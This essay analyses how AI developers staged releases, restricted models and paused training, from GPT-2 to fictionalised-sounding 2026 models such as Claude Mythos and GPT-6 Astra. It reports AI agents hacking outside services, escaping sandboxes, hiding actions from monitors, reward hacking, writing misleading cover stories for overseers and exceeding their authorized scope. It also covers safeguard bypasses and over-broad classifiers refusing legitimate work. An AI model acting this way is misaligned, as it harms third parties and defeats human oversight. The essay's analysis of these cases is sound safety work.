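The scores rose by 0.65 points between the second and third sizes but by 0.19 between the third and fourth. OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason to release the full model. Three years later, the ChatGPT team reasoned similarly when it compared its chatbot with models already on the market. The comparison is sensible for any single release, but a developer that only compares each new model with the last one could end up releasing a far more capable model without any single increase looking large.

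Another partner, a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models could write consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI also built a program that detected the full model's writing with about 95 percent accuracy, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. If one post in 100 were machine-written and the detector misjudged 5 percent of both human and machine posts, people would have written about five out of six of the posts it flagged.

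Meanwhile OpenAI monitored online forums where people had previously organized disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 from people who seemed to know little about machine learning, and this talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to press coverage of the model, so OpenAI's own warning probably helped cause it. The company could see much less of what skilled groups such as state-backed hackers were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

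Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rely on secrecy when motivated people could reproduce its results. By the time it published the full GPT-2 on November 5, 2019, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

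Critics had objected from the beginning that the delay in releasing GPT-2 hurt scientists who couldn't afford to replicate it. VentureBeat reported that others called the delay a publicity stunt by a company that had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Newspapers had described the model as too dangerous to release. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

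GPT-2 was harmless or nearly so, as its critics said, but OpenAI's decision to delay its release is easier to defend as a response to uncertainty about the model. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the concern "sounds funny now" but was highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what it had. The delay was also worthwhile for research, since it let partners study the larger versions before the public could use them. OpenAI couldn't have waited for proof that the model was safe, because monitoring forums could never have shown that the most capable abusers were uninterested. It released GPT-2 once the remaining risk seemed small and secrecy no longer achieved much.

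### Image generators

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that made pictures from written descriptions, but gave access only to a limited number of people from a waiting list. The pictures could be convincing, and OpenAI worried that people would use the model to fake pictures of real people or to make sexual and violent images. It had removed explicit images from the training data, and it blocked some requests. In July it began inviting a million people, and at the end of September it dropped the waiting list, which it said was possible because of what it had learned from early users.

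Google's researchers described Imagen, an image generator, in May 2022 but withheld its code and a public demonstration. They cited possible misuse and the stereotypes and offensive material in the web images used to train it. Google later offered Imagen to its cloud customers, and in early 2024 it made a successor available to the public.

The startup Stability AI also planned to release its Stable Diffusion model in stages, first as a service on its own computers and then as downloadable weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the service began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI officially published them in August 2022. Anyone with a good home computer could then run the model, turn off its safety filter and train it further on pictures they chose.

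OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 about five weeks later. It may have been ready to do so anyway, but the restriction had already become much less useful because people turned away from DALL-E 2 could use another image generator.

Some of the harm did occur. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported finding thousands of AI-generated child abuse images on a single dark-web forum. Their makers relied largely on openly available software. They made the images on computers that OpenAI didn't control, so its filters didn't apply. OpenAI and Google now offer newer image generators to the public with filters, but people can still run open models without them.

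### Voice cloning

Several companies have restricted access to programs that can copy a voice from a short recording, which criminals could use to impersonate people. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a speaker from a two-second sample, and withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second sample. OpenAI let a few partners use it if they obtained the speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. A few months later, Microsoft researchers announced VALL-E 2 and claimed that it matched human speech on two standard tests. They said they had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public.

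Restrictions on voice models lasted longer than those on image models. OpenAI still hadn't made Voice Engine generally available a year after announcing it, and by 2025 neither Voicebox nor VALL-E 2 was open to the public. Meta had moved on to Voicebox's successor, Audiobox, which it offered mainly through demonstrations.

The feared misuse happened with other companies' products. The startup ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service in January 2023, and within days people were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying offensive things. A year later, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs' tool, urged them not to vote.

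Holding back Voice Engine could not have prevented those calls. OpenAI had less reason to follow its rivals on voice cloning than on images, since a voice cloner was a small part of its business and a scandal in an election year would have been embarrassing. A company can evidently keep a restriction for years when it gives up little by doing so. But such restraint does the public limited good if a startup sells a similar product.

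### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more to lose in 2026, because the model it withheld was its best. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which could use it to test their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Mowshowitz thought it was the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public entirely, though Google and others had also withheld models.

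Anthropic had far better evidence for restricting Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for its decision in 2019. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Software companies could check the claims about their own products. Mowshowitz said he was taking Anthropic's word for the rest, but reasoned that a bluff would have backfired quickly with so many large firms involved.

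Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, noted that Anthropic hadn't compared the model with ordinary bug-finding software or reported how often it raised false alarms. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, which relayed her criticism, also suggested that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision to limit access. That is plausible, since Anthropic could hardly have served everyone at once, but a shortage doesn't explain why the company chose defenders as its first users.

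An unauthorized group got access to the restricted model on the first day, according to Tech Trenches, a blog that is very critical of Anthropic. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new bottleneck was verifying, reporting and fixing flaws, which people now had to do faster than they were used to.

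In the same announcement, on June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to let ordinary work through. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. Seven days later it publicly released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a harmful one would have to look clearly safe to get through. This made the safeguards stronger but less precise, and legitimate programmers and scientists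 had to put up with refusals. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved enough staff to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

On June 12 the US government interrupted the release by applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw.

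Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new ability. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

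In October, Amodei discussed the effects of the earlier delay in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had accused Anthropic of behaving like any other company in the race. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February, which means it kept them from the public for about four months. He wrote that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as quoted in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). He argued that the delay gave many companies time to prepare before AI with strong hacking ability became common, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

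Caution probably caused less than four months of delay, because a new model needs some weeks of testing anyway. Some critics also regard such warnings as marketing, a charge that goes back to GPT-2. But this is one of the clearest cases of a frontier developer withholding its best model from most paying customers. In February, the month it first had the model, Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause. Its leaders still held the model back, although no rival had agreed to wait with them.

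### GPT-6 Astra and restrictions on one ability

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more narrowly. It began releasing the model on September 3, two days after concluding that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions. In November, OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, the specialized model whose discoveries in Firefox and Linux are described in the first section.

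Axios had reported in June that OpenAI already limited unrestricted use of its cyber models to approved security researchers, companies and government partners. The Astra restriction has no announced end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes registration for the strongest cyber models at OpenAI and Anthropic as permanent, although either company could change its policy.

A company can accept a restriction on one ability much more easily than a restriction on a whole model. OpenAI could not sell the full GPT-2 to novelists while keeping it from spammers, because writing was all it did. With Astra, OpenAI can refuse requests for exploits and still charge for everything else. But the model can still write exploits, and a clever user may get around its refusals. Keeping a model on the company's own computers, with no outside users, avoids that risk. Anthropic evidently isn't satisfied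 with its own filters, since in November it held back general release of some newer models until the filters improve, Tech Trenches reported.

### When someone else releases the equivalent

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months of June. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had one in less than three. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Vetted security partners could examine the model during that time. Z.ai then published the weights for anyone to download.

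Anthropic had an interest in finding GLM-5.3 dangerous, because a dangerous open rival supports its case for regulation, but its researchers backed their concerns with figures. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web code. Mythos Preview produced them in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40.

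Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. People with the weights can also alter the model so that it refuses less while keeping most of its abilities. Irregular, a security company, met no refusals when it tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

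So a model without effective safeguards came close to Mythos Preview on at least some tests less than five months after Anthropic announced it. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones at hacking is shrinking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured it at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing center, independently judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model released four months earlier.

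These estimates are rough. The longer figure in AISI's latest range comes from only a few simulated networks, and the simulations had no human defenders. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI also warned that its tests might slightly understate what open models can do.

A restriction of this kind therefore gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on how they use it. If a partner used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in April and fixed it by July, GLM-5.3 arrived too late to exploit that flaw in an up-to-date system. If the repair was still waiting in a queue in September, the head start had helped very little. Anthropic's remark about the bottleneck matters because the ten thousand discoveries protect users only once the flaws are repaired and the repairs are installed.

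It is harder to say whether the feared wave of attacks has come. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and noted that it also helps defenders. Their estimate of its capability doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 has caused any particular break-in.

Once a public model has an equivalent ability, continuing to restrict the older model mostly slows down honest programmers, because a criminal can download GLM-5.3. Refusals may still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run an open model, and GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may differ on harder jobs than Anthropic tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have also built stronger systems since April. Restricting those is more useful than restricting what Mythos Preview could do, though if open models keep catching up faster, each new restriction will delay misuse for less time than the last.

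The image and voice cases followed the same course with less at stake. In all three cases, one company's caution delayed public access only until a less cautious company released a similar model. Z.ai's two-week wait is a modest exception. The company was committed to open release but still thought its model dangerous enough to delay, although it couldn't take the weights back if the delay proved too short.

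### Why misuse is easier to act on than misalignment

Anthropic could demonstrate the danger of Mythos Preview by asking it to break into software and counting how often it succeeded. Outsiders could repeat the test, and a bank or a browser maker could understand the result without any theory of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He calls Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic evidence that the risks have since become undeniable. He expects serious risks from AI acting on its own to come later.

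Developers can also attack a safeguard against misuse, measure how often it fails and set a standard for release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. They have no comparable measurement for alignment, since a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested.

Selecting users protects only against misuse. A developer that fears criminals can limit its model to customers it trusts, such as hospitals or power companies. If the model is misaligned, those customers are still in danger, perhaps more so because they usually give it access to important systems. Mowshowitz noted that Mythos Preview could be Anthropic's best-aligned model so far and also the one whose failures would do the most damage, since people would give it more important work and supervise it less. Restricting Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners kept it from hackers but did nothing to protect the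 partners from the model itself.

Cybersecurity misuse is unusually easy to test for, even compared with other kinds of misuse. Testers can run an exploit safely on an isolated computer and see whether it works. They would not synthesize a dangerous virus to check a chatbot's instructions, which helps explain why Anthropic's biological tests were so inconclusive. GPT-2's supposed harm was even vaguer because it depended on how millions of readers would respond to fluent nonsense.

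For misuse, as for misalignment, a failed test proves less than a successful one, because a better-prepared tester might still get a working exploit out of the model. The problem is worse for misalignment, where successful tests are also hard to interpret. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Irregular regarded this as reward hacking and advised organizations to test how well the model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom. This is a small, real example of a model ignoring instructions, but a reader could reasonably see it as either a warning about future systems or an ordinary software defect.

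In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This evidence of misalignment was harder to dismiss than earlier evidence and as concrete as an exploit, but OpenAI got it from an attack on another company instead of from a test.

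## The training pauses and cancelled releases of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to interrupt its own training, a more drastic step than delaying a product. By December OpenAI had done this twice and had also cancelled a release. Anthropic had paused some of its training and postponed the start of a new model. These were the main stops:

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | When, in 2026 | Did an incident come first? |
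|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks, over by August 18 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | August 7 to September 3 | No |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed August 31 | Yes |
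| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, cancellation reported September 28 | No |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November into January | No |
| Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | From November, until its filters improve | No |
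| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to build more capable ones | 14 days after training ends | No |

### OpenAI after the break-in

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, along with four other services that the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped all jobs in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

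OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, a kind of work that OpenAI did not always monitor. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

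Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that it had restricted internal use of a long-horizon model, one that can work on a task for a long time without a person directing each step.

The company's leaders chose to take the two-week pause, although no capability threshold required it. Astra, the first model to get a Critical rating, had no part in the break-in.

OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, after it had ended, and did not say when it had begun. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development," as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had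 paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and reassigned the engineers to secure its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. It wanted to learn from smaller experiments how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, and to gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on August 28, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI published no figure for how much evidence of alignment was enough. That is much harder to judge than whether a training cluster has been cut off from the internet, which a company can check fairly directly.

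The evidence OpenAI did publish, in *Path to Astra*, came partly from a test modeled on the break-in. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and added bait, so that a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, attempted a break-in in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

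That is a large improvement, but the significance of a zero score depends on the number of tests. After 100 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would probably pass such a test, yet it would overstep about 100 times in 100,000 tasks. The test also copied a failure that OpenAI already knew about, so a zero score is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

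### Slowing Astra

On August 7 OpenAI slowed Astra because the model, though it had not harmed anyone, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily shared its plans with the administration.

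In August Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment." Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. OpenAI's later tests suggest otherwise, and on September 1 the company called Astra its most aligned model to date. Altman's statement doesn't imply misalignment, since a more capable model can be too dangerous for the existing precautions even if it behaves better than the last one.

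On September 3, OpenAI released Astra, 27 days after the announcement that the company would slow the release down. It trained Astra in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing. Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Anthropic's pauses in August

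On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called the contrast with OpenAI "a bit of a script flip," because Anthropic was better known for caution.

Anthropic had stopped some work, however. On July 30 it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. On August 31 it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings where models practice tasks, and some give models more dangerous tools than others.

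The two statements are compatible, because one was about Anthropic's most capable models as a whole and the other was about particular tests and exercises. Both companies were stopping some kinds of training and continuing others, but someone who read only the August headlines would have thought that OpenAI was pausing and Anthropic was not.

### Eleven days in September

On September 20, a research model in training got limited internet access that it should not have had, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, but in October OpenAI gave the September incident as the reason.

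The September pause was shorter than the summer one but broader. The summer pause applied to reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment and to some jobs in the research clusters. The September pause also restricted OpenAI's own use of its best models, and the company resumed training and internal use together on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

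OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, explained that OpenAI had built offline environments for training and testing, and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

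That claim is modest, which makes it more believable, and it does not rule out a route that would take more effort. The exercise also revealed weaknesses that the August measures had missed, so if OpenAI thought in August that those measures were enough, it was mistaken.

On October 22, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face incident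 was one of many.

OpenAI itself decided when it had met its condition for restarting. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. In the same post, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

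### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On September 28, while training was stopped, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, the limits on what it may do and access.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for being far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorized scope. The next version of Astra was bad enough at this that OpenAI would not sell it, so developers can't assume that good behavior in one version carries over to the next.

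The cancellation also supports the view that organizations can act without solving alignment. OpenAI needed a test that could detect the model overstepping its limits and leaders who would accept the result, but it didn't need to know why the model behaved that way. Unlike the restrictions on GPT-2 or Claude Mythos Preview, the decision responded to the model's own behavior, which limiting access to trusted customers would not have fixed.

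OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, though. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it sold GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller and cheaper model in the same generation. It was also preparing a replacement, and published the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17, 47 days after it resumed training.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasized quality and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the model's API price by 20 percent.

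The safety results were less impressive. According to the system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model's alignment results were mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, and some were worse. The model was also the first OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI had evidently not waited for a clear advance in alignment. After the cancelled model, alignment seems to have returned to roughly the level of the model already on the market. The ChatGPT team had also compared its chatbot with earlier models, but such a comparison is less reassuring now because a more capable model can do more damage each time it oversteps, even if it oversteps no more often.

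### Anthropic's delays in November

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reported that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about an upcoming one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

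He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between two companies is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. The delay will set Anthropic back less if its researchers and computers are useful elsewhere in the meantime, and pretraining is only one stage of building a model. Still, Anthropic gave up time when nothing had gone wrong and no rival had promised to do the same. Karnofsky had argued earlier in the year that pausing alone did little good, but the pause he had in mind might have lasted years. A delay of six weeks evidently seemed acceptable.

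Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

The fixed 14-day wait slows Anthropic little today but would slow it much more in the situation Amodei fears, where AI speeds up development. If Anthropic produced a new frontier model every three months, the wait would add about 15 percent to each cycle. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the wait would double it. Even if training took no time, a company that needed each model to help build the next could build at most about 26 generations a year. Anthropic can drop the rule at any time, and it decides which models count as advancing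 the frontier.

Amodei listed pausing model launches among Anthropic's voluntary practices. In November the company was holding back general release of some new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was still using unreleased models itself, and one of its mathematicians used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Amodei wrote that developers have to slow down enough to navigate "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely, but he does not want a complete stop.

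### Stops that followed an incident, and stops that did not

OpenAI's two pauses, its hold on the large run and Anthropic's August pauses came after a model had broken into something or escaped its limits. The slowing of Astra, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November measures came before the models concerned had caused any known harm.

With the partial exception of Astra, the companies interrupted training only after an incident. When they acted before one, they postponed a release or the start of a run, or set a rule for models they had not yet built. This is roughly what one would expect, since companies lose more by stopping once a run has begun, and an incident gives the people who want to stop a specific event to cite.

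The pauses that followed incidents were useful mainly for containment. OpenAI blocked internet access, isolated its systems and improved its monitoring, and engineers can do much of that in a few weeks. OpenAI also applied its alignment techniques to more stages of training, but pauses of two weeks or 11 days were too short to produce the missing theory of alignment. A supporter of the science-first view could therefore think that the pauses were sensible but did not reduce the main danger.

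Containment still matters. OpenAI pointed out in October that models in development may not have completed their safety training, and that it often tests them without the safeguards that customers' models have. According to its own retrospective tests, those safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, OpenAI could have prevented this accident with precautions it already knew how to take, without any advance in alignment.

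The precautionary stops are harder to assess, because a delay that prevents an accident looks the same as an unnecessary one. OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra is the easiest to defend, since the company had seen the model fail. Anthropic's pretraining delay is based on a judgment about a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What kept shipping

Customers would have noticed few of these pauses, because the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, the day after disclosing that it had paused some training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, between its own two pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, while OpenAI's training was stopped. OpenAI compared its new models with Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November, so Anthropic had released that model by then.

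Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its faster, cheaper model line, on September 2. On September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google and Business Today. The timing illustrates the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI complained of, but Google must have been developing the model for months, so an 11-day pause can't have made much difference to it.

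The Washington Post observed that leading companies had continued to release advanced models despite their public calls to slow down, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This is a fair criticism of promises to slow the whole field. But a company can release a model it has already trained while pausing training of the next one. Any effect of the pause will appear later, and outsiders can't easily see it because they don't know when the next model would otherwise have arrived.

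### What employees told Axios

By late November, the debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic had shifted to whether their best models should ever be released to the public. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios that many employees of both companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

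According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Like Pachocki's essay, the sources warned that reinforcement learning makes models better at gaming their rewards and that the most advanced models reveal less of their reasoning. They went further than Pachocki in claiming that internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or had written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them.

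Researchers and other employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the pretraining delay and said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us."

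There are good reasons to be careful with this report. Mills did not name her sources, so readers can't tell how many work at either company, how senior they are, or whether they have used the models themselves. Some of the people who described the debates were outside the companies. Two dozen people are too few to establish what "many" employees think, and worried employees are more likely to call a reporter than contented ones. Mills also did not identify the models or publish test results, so readers can't check the most alarming claim, about hidden reasoning. The headline called the models too powerful "to ever release," although some of her sources think the problems can be solved.

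Still, much of what the sources said matches the public record. Hubinger wrote under his own name in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." OpenAI had cancelled a model for going beyond its limits. The petition that more than 1,200 AI employees signed is further evidence of concern, though the signers don't necessarily believe that the latest models can never be released. It is reasonable to believe that serious disagreement exists at both companies, but to suspend judgment on how widespread it is and how the unreleased models behave.

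Some people at the companies and in the wider research community want to keep future frontier models internal, perhaps sharing the benefits through narrower products for science or business. That would guard against misuse but do much less about models that act on their own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test that no customer had access to, and the September incident also happened before any release.

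OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out protections for internal use, such as alignment tests and close monitoring, separately from those for release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that cancels a release but lets its staff go on using the model reduces the danger from release but not the danger from internal use. It can also still use the model to help build the next one, a use that Anthropic's 14-day wait postpones.

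## Telling safety delays from commercial ones, and counting them

Outsiders learned about most of the 2026 pauses from the companies that paused. A company with a late model has a reason to blame safety, because "we are being careful" sounds better to customers and investors than "the model isn't good enough yet." Anyone who wants to know whether a safety culture can stop a model needs to work out which delays were about safety.

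### What an outsider can check

A company's claim that a delay is for safety is weak evidence by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay seems equally likely to be about safety or business, and that companies claim safety 95 percent of the time when that is the reason and 60 percent of the time when the reason is business. The claim should then raise the probability of a safety motive from 50 percent to only 61. A specific finding that other people can check is stronger evidence. If companies with a safety reason name one 70 percent of the time and the others only 10 percent, naming one raises the probability from 50 percent to 88.

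The useful questions are therefore ones that a company with a disappointing model would struggle to answer well:

- Did it state beforehand what would make it stop?
- Does it name a specific finding, such as a failed test?
- What did the delay cost it?
- What work did it do in the time?
- Is there a condition for restarting?
- Did anyone outside the company confirm any of this?
- Would a weak model or a shortage of computing power explain the delay just as well?

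The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is based on the idea of stating the reason for a delay beforehand. Safety frameworks contain such commitments. OpenAI's slowing of Astra passes this test because the company's framework had named the Critical threshold more than a year earlier.

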